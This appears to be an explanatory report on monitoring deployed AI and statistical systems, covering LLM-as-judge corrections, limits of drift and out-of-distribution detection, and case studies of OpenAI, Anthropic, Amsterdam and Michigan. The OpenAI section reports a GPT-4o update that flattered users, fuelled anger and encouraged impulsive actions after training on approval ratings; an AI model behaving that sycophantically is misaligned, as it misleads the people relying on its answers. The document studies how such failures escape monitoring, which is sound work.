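When an agency uses a language model to answer claimants' questions, someone has to read an answer to know whether it is correct. Human graders are slow, so many organizations use another language model as a judge. These judges are cheap enough to grade every answer, but their mistakes distort the average grade.

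Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for this. They use a judge that approves 90% of correct answers and also 30% of incorrect ones. Suppose the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 50%. The judge approves 78% of answers before the fall and 60% after it, so a loss of 30 points looks like one of 18. The correction is a general form of the calculation that turned the number of flags into an error rate:

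true share correct = (share approved + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula converts 60% back into 50% (0.3 / 0.6). To use it, the agency needs human grades for some answers so that it can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

The correction reduces human grading only if the judge is accurate enough. When half the answers are correct, human graders working alone need to grade about 384 answers to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, correcting the weak judge takes about 640 human grades, even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of answers. Correcting a judge that is right 95% of the time about both correct and incorrect answers takes only about 90.

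Agreement with humans, like accuracy, can make a judge look better than it is. If 85% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect human grader 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce. That judge would score 0, and a perfect judge would score 1.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On a test of human preferences between two answers, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. On questions with objectively correct answers, the best judges did much better, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching 0.88, but the weakest scored 0.27. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the preference test and twentieth on the objective one, so a judge's result on a public test does little to predict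 its performance on questions about benefits.

Norman and colleagues also found that consistency is a poor sign of accuracy. Two judges each gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, but they strongly favored answers in a particular position. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that judges also prefer their own writing. Using a different model as the judge may help less than it seems, because models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, according to research cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that a panel of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias.

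A judge can also do well on human writing but worse on the writing that an agency needs to check. In *BenGER* (2026), a model graded answers to German legal problems, and its average mark was almost the same as that of human reviewers who did not know who had written the answers. A stricter test compared the judge with one expert to see whether it could replace a human grader. GPT-5.4-mini passed on answers by humans and failed on answers by language models. There were too few reviewers to establish the difference statistically, but the result suggests that human-written examples are a poor way to check a judge of machine-written answers.

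Human grades contain mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these carry over into the estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Those estimates can also become outdated. Lee and colleagues' correction still works if the share of correct answers changes, but not if the judge starts making different mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that one set of human grades may not suit answers from different models, and that corrections based on few grades can be unstable. An agency should therefore collect new human grades whenever the provider updates the system or the judge.

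### Confirming a decline and finding its cause

A single alert is weak evidence because 5% of tests would produce one by chance. Before starting an expensive repair, the agency can ask other reviewers to recheck the disputed labels and then draw a second random sample. If nothing has changed, the chance that both samples produce a false alarm is 1 in 400. When a wrong decision could cut off someone's income, the agency may need to suspend automatic use of the flags while it checks.

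The agency can then check whether the system or the claims have changed by running old claims through the current system and comparing the scores with those from launch. If the scores differ, something inside the system has changed, such as a conversion program or the model version. If they are the same, the likely cause is a change in the new claims, in the data arriving from outside or in how caseworkers use the flags. The agency has to keep the old claims in their original form for this test, because claims saved after conversion would bypass a faulty conversion program.

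If the scores match, the agency can start looking for the cause by finding where the errors are. Dolin and colleagues suggest comparing which cases a model gets right before and after deployment, then looking for the subgroup above a minimum size where performance fell most. A model can improve for employees and get worse for self-employed people while its overall accuracy stays the same. But searching hundreds of subgroups will turn up some that look bad by chance, so the agency should check the result on new cases.

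### Choosing a repair

The repair should match the cause of the error. If a supplier has started sending monthly instead of annual income, the agency should convert the figures to annual income and leave the model unchanged. It should also rescore the claims it processed while the feed was wrong, because correcting the feed doesn't correct decisions people have already received.

If the only change is that errors have become less common, the agency can recalibrate the model by adjusting its probabilities without changing the order of the claims. In the label-shift example, it would multiply every claim's odds of error by 0.47. It needs only a good estimate of the new error rate, which a random audit provides.

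Recalibration cannot help with the savings rule, because the model does not score the 500 newly faulty claims as risky. It needs retraining on examples of the new error, but an audit of 250 random claims a month would find only about 12 examples a month, or 150 a year. Until the agency has enough examples, it could use a simple written rule to select a larger sample of claims for caseworkers to review, such as claims from people whose past records show savings.

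Rolling back to an earlier version is a quick fix when an update caused the problem and the old version is still available. It doesn't help when the problem comes from a change in the law, and the old version may not work with answers from a new form.

Keeping a degraded model in use is sometimes safer than pausing it. Suppose a model's precision has fallen from 47% to 35%, so caseworkers find 600 errors in the 1,700 claims it flags each month. If they opened 1,700 claims at random instead, they would find about 170. Because pausing the model would mean finding 430 fewer errors a month, the agency might keep using it while preparing a repair. If most of the false flags fall on one group, such as claimants with irregular incomes, the agency could stop using the model for that group only.

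Retiring a model makes sense when, even after repair, it would do little better than a cheaper alternative. If a written rule finds 550 errors in the same 1,700 files, a model that finds 600 may not justify its upkeep. An agency should also consider retiring a model if the labels needed to check it are unavailable. The agency has to keep the records after the model is retired, because claimants may still appeal decisions that relied on it.

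### Retraining on the model's own results

Retraining can make the new model repeat the old one's mistakes. Suppose the agency retrains on its case records and treats every unreviewed claim as sound. The savings rule made 500 claims faulty and the old model flagged 50 of them, so the training data labels the other 450 as sound. The new model learns that such claims are nearly always sound. If it then flags 2% of the next 500, the new records will label only ten as faulty.

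Leaving out the unreviewed claims reduces the training data to 1,700 flagged claims, 47% of which contain an error, so the new model will greatly overestimate the risk of an ordinary claim. The data also contains no examples of the kinds of claim that the old model never flagged. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes this kind of repeated retraining for a lender or employer who sees outcomes only for applicants above a cut-off. In its simplest example, every model with a positive parameter accepts the same type of applicant, and those applicants all have the same outcome. However often the lender retrains, the data contains nothing about the people it turned away.

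Random reviews break this cycle. According to Henderson and colleagues, the IRS trained its main risk model on its random audits and not on its audits of suspicious returns. This loses some information, since those returns contain many errors, but it prevents the model from selecting its own training data. DWP feeds the outcomes of its reviews back into the universal credit advances model, and the control group should supply some cases the model would not have selected. The NAO notes that DWP therefore has to keep updating its assessment of whether the model is fair.

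Another hazard is that decisions can change the outcomes themselves, as with the Scottish patients whose doctors may have kept them out of the hospital. Frequent retraining is also risky, because a model that updates itself continually can follow chance fluctuations and lose accuracy without anyone noticing. Dolin and colleagues add that this may widen performance gaps for underrepresented groups. Before switching versions, the agency can run both on the same randomly audited claims, since neither version selected them, and check the results for each large subgroup.

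### Updates authorized in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize some changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer usually has to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change to a device. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

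The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalized in December 2024, recommends that a plan for modifying a device have three parts: a description of each planned modification, the methods for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing the new version, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The manufacturer needs to set the pass marks for the tests beforehand, so that it cannot lower the standard after a disappointing result.

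A benefits agency could adopt a similar plan without FDA involvement. The plan might let the technical team recalibrate the model every quarter and retrain it once a year on randomly audited claims. A new version would have to catch at least 80% of errors overall and 75% in each large subgroup, and the team would keep the old version in case it needed to roll back. Senior officials would still have to decide whether to add a new data source or use the scores to stop payments automatically. They would also have to decide whether to retrain the model after the savings law, because the law changes what counts as an error and the old pass marks would no longer measure the same thing.

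## Why a monitor misses failures that nobody specified

Some failures can continue without an alert because of what the agency chooses to record, which baseline it uses, where it sets the alert threshold and which subgroups it calculates results for separately.

### Four ways a failure can escape

The fictional benefits agency records claims, flags and caseworkers' decisions, but not the letters it sends. Suppose someone updates the letter template and accidentally deletes the appeal deadline. Precision stays at 47% and sensitivity at 80%, while claimants with a good case miss their chance to appeal. If the agency counts appeals, it will see fewer, but managers might take that as a sign of better decisions.

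To detect this failure, the agency would have to record something else, such as the text of a sample of letters. A more sophisticated analysis of the existing records would not help. If every possible set of those records is exactly as likely with the failure as without it, any monitor that uses only those records will raise an alert equally often in both cases.

A monitor can also miss a failure that is part of its baseline. Suppose the scanning software has dropped the second page of every paper claim since launch, so the model misses most of the errors on those pages. The agency measured the baseline with this fault present, so later results match the baseline. A monitor that flags any unusual change might raise its first alert when someone fixes the software. Comparing sensitivity with a fixed requirement, such as 85%, would reveal the shortfall only if the faulty system fell below that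 requirement.

Some failures are too small to reach the alert threshold. An alert set three points below the baseline may not go off when precision falls from 47% to 45% and stays there, although the agency then wrongly flags 34 more claimants a month, or about 400 a year. Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious each mistake is. If a software fault stops all payments to three families a month, accuracy falls by only 0.03 points.

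Averages can hide a much larger failure in a small part of the caseload. Suppose accuracy falls by 30 points, from 89% to 59%, for 4% of claims. The change in the overall figure is

0.04 × 30 = 1.2 percentage points

An alert set for a 2-point fall in overall accuracy gives the agency no warning, although the system now gives wrong results for 120 more claims a month. Accuracy in this group would have to fall by 50 points to trigger the alert. If accuracy on the other 96% of claims rose by 1.25 points, the improvement would offset the loss and overall accuracy would not change. For a group that makes up 2% of claims, even a fall from 89% to zero would lower overall accuracy by less than 2 points.

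Calculating accuracy by subgroup helps only if someone has defined the right subgroups. Suppose the problem affects people whose employers pay them every four weeks, while the agency tracks results by age and type of employment. If these people make up 4% of every tracked subgroup, accuracy in each one also falls by 1.2 points. The agency can't solve this by tracking every combination of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and each would average about ten claims and one error a month.

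### Why no test is equally sensitive to every change

An agency might try to avoid these choices by running a general test for any change in its data, such as a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether data come from a particular distribution. The test's power is the probability that it raises an alert when they do not. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that every such test has substantial power against small changes in only a limited number of directions.

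A direction is a pattern of change, such as a general rise in incomes, or more incomes at both extremes and fewer in the middle. The theorem counts directions that are orthogonal, which roughly means that they are uncorrelated with each other. If α is the test's false alarm rate and K is the size of the change relative to sampling noise, then

sum over all directions of (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1)

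The right-hand side is a fixed budget that the test has to divide among the directions. With a false alarm rate of 5% and a K of 2, the budget is about 2.5. A test designed for a single direction would detect a change of that size 64% of the time. A test that covers many directions equally must do worse:

| Directions covered equally | Highest possible chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55% |
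| 100 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 10% |

With 1,000 directions, the test is at most about twice as likely to raise an alert when something has changed as when nothing has.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the shares of old and new cases below each value, is most sensitive to changes in the median. Suppose the agency divides incomes into 20 bands, each with 5% of claimants. A new form then leads people to round their incomes, which moves a fifth of the claimants in every other band into the band above. The bands now contain 4%, 6%, 4%, 6% and so on. The share of claimants below any given income has changed by at most about one percentage point, so with 10,000 claims in each period the test would usually raise no alert at the 1% significance level. A test that compares the bands one by one would almost certainly detect the change.

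Janssen's proof uses a Gaussian shift model, an idealized version of comparing large samples. It applies to changes that are small relative to sampling noise, and collecting more data makes a given change easier to detect. Four times as many claims would double K from 2 to 4, and the formula would then place no useful limit on a test covering 1,000 directions, though the limit would still apply to smaller changes. Tests that adapt to the data are subject to the same limit. In a later paper, *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, Janssen found that when a test has to cover many dimensions, even the best possible average power becomes flat compared with that of specialized tests.

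The theorem does not show that harmful changes tend to lie in the directions where a test is weak. Janssen considers the result unsurprising and advises statisticians to find out which changes their software's tests detect best, then use some knowledge of which changes matter to choose a test. An agency that follows this advice has to decide in advance which changes to look for.

### When a detector can learn to recognize unfamiliar cases

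Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, checks each case as it arrives and sets aside any that differ from the training data. The detector learns only from ordinary cases, because nobody has examples of the unfamiliar ones yet. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when this can work. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough ordinary examples, gets as close as desired to the best available rule, whichever permitted kind of unfamiliar case turns up.

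Detection is provably not learnable if unfamiliar cases can be of any kind. The main obstacle is overlap between ordinary and unfamiliar cases. Suppose a new kind of fraud produces claims identical to some honest ones. If one in 100 of these claims is fraudulent, the best rule is probably to accept them, but if 99 in 100 are, it is to flag them. The training data contains only ordinary claims, so it can't show which rule is right.

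Detection can fail even without overlap. Suppose the training data includes incomes of £21,300 and £21,400 but none of £21,350. An income of £21,350 could be an ordinary one that has not come up yet or a sign of something new. Fang and colleagues proved that for detectors based on fully connected neural networks, a standard design, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A form with 40 yes-or-no questions meets that condition, but it has about a trillion possible sets of answers, so the guarantee could require far more claims than an agency will ever receive.

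Detection can be learnable, however, when unfamiliar images clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the analysis to detectors judged by AUC, which measures how well they rank ordinary cases above unfamiliar ones. Both papers conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

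In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved that a lack of overlap between ordinary and unfamiliar cases is not enough on its own to make detection learnable, even if the detector can use any rule and there is no advance limit on the number of examples. But detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates the two. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. If the ordinary cases also fit within a region of known size, it's possible to say in advance how many examples are enough.

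That number can still be very large. If the region is 50 times as wide as the minimum distance, one input gives about 50 small intervals to cover with examples, two inputs give 2,500 small squares, and five give more than 300 million cells. Real data usually fills only a small part of this space, which may be one reason detectors do better than the theory suggests. Garov and Chaudhuri say detection works reasonably well in practice and suggest that real data and the standard benchmarks may have helpful properties.

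An agency could therefore use a detector to find claims unlike any earlier ones. But the detector would miss the ordinary-looking claims that the new savings rule made faulty.

### Why estimating accuracy requires an assumption

Checking for unfamiliar cases does not show how many decisions are wrong. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, considered an organization that knows everything about its old cases, including their outcomes, and everything about its new cases except their outcomes. They proved that it can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new cases only if its assumptions about how the new cases differ from the old ones are enough to determine P(y|x), the probability of each outcome for a given input.

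If the agency could calculate the accuracy of any model without knowing the outcomes, it could compare two models that differ only in their answers for one type of claim. It could then work out from the difference in their accuracy how often claims of that type contain an error. Estimating accuracy for every possible model is therefore as hard as finding the right answers.

The agency's fall from 1,700 flags to 1,350 shows why the assumption matters, because label shift and covariate shift could each explain it:

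| Explanation | Precision | Errors missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift: claimants make fewer errors | 30% | 100 | 89.5% |
| Covariate shift: fewer claimants have the characteristics that the model flags | 47% | 208 | 90.8% |

Garg and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no method gives the right error rate under both kinds of shift. If the agency makes no assumptions, it also has to allow for concept drift, and the true accuracy could then be almost anything.

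Methods that estimate accuracy without outcomes can still be useful. Garg and colleagues developed one called Average Thresholded Confidence. At launch, the agency's model is wrong about 11% of claims, so the method finds the confidence level below which 11% of claims fall. If 18% of claims fall below that level a year later, the estimated error rate is 18%. In tests on image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The benchmarks included blurred or otherwise corrupted images, new versions of old datasets, and types of subject missing from the training data.

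Garg and colleagues point out that their method must also fail on some changes. The new savings rule does not change the forms, so the same 11% of claims would fall below the agency's confidence level. But the true error rate would be 15%, with 850 false flags and 650 missed errors among 10,000 claims.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

An older argument concerns what an organization can do about a problem it has detected. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) described a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in each cell. He first assumed that no outcome appears twice in a column, so two disturbances that receive the same response never have the same result. Under this assumption, even the best strategy for 12 disturbances and three responses leaves at least four (12/3) different outcomes.

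If only one of those outcomes is acceptable, the three responses can deal with at most three of the 12 disturbances. Ashby gives the example of a press photographer with 20 subjects that differ in exposure and distance, who needs a camera with at least 20 settings to produce uniform negatives. He called whatever chooses the response a regulator, and his law of requisite variety states that the regulator's range of responses limits how far it can reduce the variety of outcomes.

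The law also implies that a regulator can respond only to the information it receives. A program that responds automatically to a single monitor with two possible results, alert or no alert, can choose between only two actions. It could pause the model after an alert, but it could not tell whether to repair the income data or retrain the model. Twelve such monitors could give 4,096 combinations of results, but the combinations would help only if different faults produced different ones and someone knew what each one meant.

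A regulator doesn't always need as many responses as there are disturbances, although people often state the law that way. Ashby allowed for several disturbances having the same outcome under the same response. If each of the agency's three responses worked for four faults, the agency could handle all 12. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison with two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements.

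Pausing the model is a response of this kind, because it limits the damage from many different faults. The agency can pause the model without knowing the cause, but it has to know that something is wrong. Ashby derived the law from the arrangement of the table and wrote that it does not depend on experiments. The law therefore cannot show how many different faults an agency will face or how many a single response can fix. It supports the case against monitoring only where different failures need different responses.

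### Unforeseen causes and unforeseen effects

A monitor can detect a failure whose cause nobody foresaw, so these arguments don't show that monitoring detects only anticipated failures. If the agency audits random claims and measures sensitivity, it can detect a fall from 80% to 70% whether the cause is a new law, a broken data feed or a fraud scheme that nobody has heard of. Researchers likewise found the drop in the University of Pennsylvania cancer model's sensitivity although nobody had predicted the pandemic.

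Anomaly detectors extend this, because nobody has to list the anomalies in advance. A detector might flag 40 claims with almost identical wording, even if its designers had not considered organized fraud. Rao and colleagues list tracking unforeseen outputs and identifying unexpected consequences among the purposes of monitoring after deployment. They also say validated methods are still at an early stage, so their report is better evidence of what people want from monitoring than of what it achieves.

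What matters is whether the failure affects something the agency measures. The table gives an invented example of each combination:

| | The failure changes a monitored quantity | The failure changes no monitored quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen cause | A new savings law lowers sensitivity in the random audit | A planned update to the letters removes the appeal deadline |
| Unforeseen cause | A supplier changes its income data without notice and precision falls | Eligible people hear about the investigations and stop claiming |

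A random audit cannot detect the failure at the bottom right, because people who don't claim are not in the caseload. Every result about the remaining claims could be correct while families go without money they are entitled to. Monitoring the total number of claims might reveal a decline, but the agency could not tell from that number alone whether eligible people had been frightened away or fewer people needed help.

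Monitoring a quantity can also reveal a failure it was not meant to detect. Suppose the agency tracks phone calls to plan staffing. If the appeal deadline disappears from the letters, calls might rise by 30% as people ask how to challenge a decision. The alert would lead someone to investigate, even though the person who set up the monitor did not anticipate the failure or its effects.

Apart from chance alerts, a monitor detects a failure only if, within a group the agency tracks, the failure moves a recorded quantity far enough from its baseline to cross the alert threshold. This is true whether or not anyone foresaw the cause. In an anomaly detector, the quantity may be a measure of how unusual a case is, but someone still has to choose the data and the measure.

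This claim follows almost directly from the definition of a monitor, so it is hard to dispute but does not show how serious the problem is. That depends on how many harmful failures leave the monitored quantities nearly unchanged. Nobody can find that number by counting alerts, because an agency with no alerts might have a system that works well or monitors that record the wrong things.

### How little testing monitors have had

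The research on existing monitors does not settle the question either, because few of them have had a live test. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues sort the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool by how their authors evaluated it:

| Evaluation | Sources | Share of the 78 |
|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 | 58% |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 | 31% |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 | 12% |

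The small number of live evaluations is surprising because the review focused on monitoring in real use. It included an approach only if practitioners had developed or used it, or if there was evidence of real-world deployment. A test on a benchmark or in a simulation was not enough.

Some evaluations are missing because of the kinds of sources the review covers. Of its 94 sources, 37 are academic and 57 are gray literature, which includes company blogs, preprints and software documentation. Manuals for monitoring tools do not normally report experiments. The review found that most of the evidence on generative AI comes from gray literature and vendors' claims. Companies may also have run tests they never published. The reviewers examined only the first 200 Google results and excluded gray literature whose terms restrict research use or comparisons with competitors, so they may have missed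 some commercial tools.

No source in the review covers a whole production system, which makes it harder to trace a fault that starts in one part and causes harm in another. If a conversion program lists separated claimants as single and the agency then sends them the wrong letters, the model's scores may look normal. Staff would need to compare the original forms, the converted data and the letters to find the cause.

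More controlled evaluations would help agencies compare tools, but they would provide little evidence about failures that nobody has thought of. Researchers often test a monitor by adding a known fault to old data or a simulation, as Lafrance and colleagues did. If a monitor detects 45 of 50 such faults, its sensitivity is 90% for the kinds of fault the researchers chose. An agency can't assume that the monitor would also detect 90% of the failures that occur in use.

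## Failures that monitoring missed and how they were found

Two AI companies, a Dutch city, a US state and an Australian government agency have each been involved in a failure that is now public in some detail. These failures fall into three classes, according to what the people responsible for the system knew:

- Unforeseen: they had not identified the problem as a risk.
- Foreseen but unmeasured: they knew about the risk, but none of their checks could detect it.
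- Measured and ignored: a check produced evidence of the failure, and they did not act on it.

A single case can include more than one class of failure. Much of the evidence comes from the organizations involved, which have a reason to describe a failure as unforeseen rather than say they ignored it.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the pre-release checks. The company tested the model on questions in subjects such as math and coding, ran safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users, and had experienced employees talk to it. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results with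 those of the old version.

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were too geared toward pleasing people. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this. One was a new reward signal, a score that the model is trained to increase. It was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

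The A/B test also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test that counts the same kind of ratings shows an improvement. The test was therefore a poor check for this fault, however many users took part.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, employees watching early usage and user feedback could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. OpenAI does not say how much it learned from its own monitoring and how much from users.

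OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying related problems, but no test before release tracked it. Some expert testers also said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test results and users' reactions were good.

OpenAI now calls that the wrong decision. It is less clear how much weight the testers' unease deserved at the time, because the company does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about every update, acting on those doubts would have blocked the good ones too.

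After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B test results look good. Previously, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) mostly to track progress, and the results could not directly block a release. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates first.

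### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also try out the new version themselves and release it to a small group first. These checks missed three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the following dates:

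| Fault | Start | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Fix released September 4, with rollout to all platforms by September 18 |
| Server misconfiguration | August 25 | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | September 2 |
| Compiler fault | August 25–26 | The model sometimes lost the most likely next word from its options | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

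The routing error initially affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If a quarter of those requests received a wrong answer instead of a right one, overall accuracy would fall by 0.2 percentage points. On a 1,000-question test where the model normally scores 80%, the score varies by about 1.3 points by chance, which would hide a drop that small.

On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Under the same assumption, accuracy would then fall by 4 points, enough for the test to detect if its questions passed through the faulty routing. Anthropic says it will now run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch this kind of error, which suggests that its earlier evaluations did not cover those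 systems well enough.

The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. Once a request went to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message misrouted, while others saw nothing unusual, which made the complaints look contradictory.

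Users noticed first and began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with a routine change made that day. Privacy controls also slowed the investigation, because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback.

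All three faults appear to have been unforeseen, though engineers had seen a symptom similar to the compiler fault's. In December 2024 they found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely word, and they added a workaround. They removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a second fault, which then began to affect users. Nobody could yet tell the early complaints from ordinary ones, so calling them "measured and ignored" would be too harsh, but the description fits the reports of late August somewhat better.

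Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working version from a broken one. It also planned tools for investigating complaints without giving up users' privacy. The company still asks users to report problems, because it does not expect evaluations and monitoring to be enough.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

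Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate. It also wanted to avoid discrimination, so the model's 15 inputs did not include gender or nationality, and the city tested the results for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, gives results for the first version of the model:

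| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first measure shows bias against non-Dutch applicants and the second shows the opposite. Amsterdam chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To correct the bias, the city changed the weight the model gave each past case, based on the applicant's nationality and whether the case had deserved investigation. In further tests, the gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared.

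The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, reports that the city monitored whether the model was unbiased and whether it worked better than caseworkers. The model failed on both counts. It flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was no better at choosing them. Its bias had also changed direction, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. Lighthouse Reports found that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

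Some of this reversal could be due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in six. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 30. The pilot was large enough to cast doubt on the earlier tests but probably too small to measure the new bias precisely.

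Lighthouse Reports writes that the pilot ran from June to August 2023. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public database of government algorithms, gives April to July. The sources also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications separately. The city needed that comparison to judge whether the model was an improvement. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was ending the experiment.

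The city found the reversed bias itself. It had foreseen bias by nationality and gender, measured it during the pilot and acted on the result, so monitoring caught a failure that testing had missed. Journalists found another bias that the city had missed. Applicants with children were more likely to be false positives, and correcting the bias by nationality had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

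A city spokesperson told the reporters that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. This bias was foreseeable, and perhaps foreseen, because Amsterdam had previously used a scorecard that treated parenthood as a risk factor for fraud. The city also had the data to measure it, since it later calculated results for parents at the reporters' request.

Amsterdam stopped using the Smart Check model instead of adding a new check to it. The city returned to having caseworkers screen applications, although its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on bias among caseworkers but, according to the Pulitzer Center, postponed it several times. The register entry now lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing applications.

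### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's case is older and involves a system that worked largely by fixed rules. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that it operated without human backup from October 1, 2013 to August 7, 2015. For those 22 months, the agency lacked the most direct check on accuracy, which was to have an employee compare each fraud finding with the evidence before it took effect.

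Many of the fraud findings were wrong. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in this period, and the state reviewed some of them and found errors in 93% of those, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people. It also reviewed about 28,000 other cases in which staff had some part. By May 2017 it had checked 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

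The agency's practice of averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter contributed to 72% of those reversals. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, averaging would assign them $462 for every week. They would then appear to have worked while claiming benefits and to have hidden the income. The calculation worked as its designers intended, so a check for software faults would not have found the problem.

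The agency reversed a finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to obtain. A reversal therefore shows that the agency could not support its accusation, and a few of the accused may still have broken the rules. The lower reversal rate in cases that involved staff suggests that human review helped, but those cases may have differed in other ways. Even in those cases, the agency could not support almost half of the findings it rechecked.

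People outside the agency did much to expose the problem. Local television reporters had covered false accusations for about a year when the state's Auditor General published a critical audit in April 2016, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that a review by the auditor that February had found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the other 92% is not an error rate for the whole system, but a sound process would rarely lose that many appeals.

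The agency had also made appeals less useful as evidence of wrong decisions. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. As with the fictional agency's missing appeal deadline, a low number of appeals would not have shown that most decisions were correct.

The Michigan failure is best described as "measured and ignored", because appeal decisions were evidence that the findings were wrong. It is unclear which managers saw the pattern and when. If nobody compiled the appeal results until the auditor did, the failure was instead foreseen but unmeasured, since the right to appeal exists because officials expect some decisions to be wrong.

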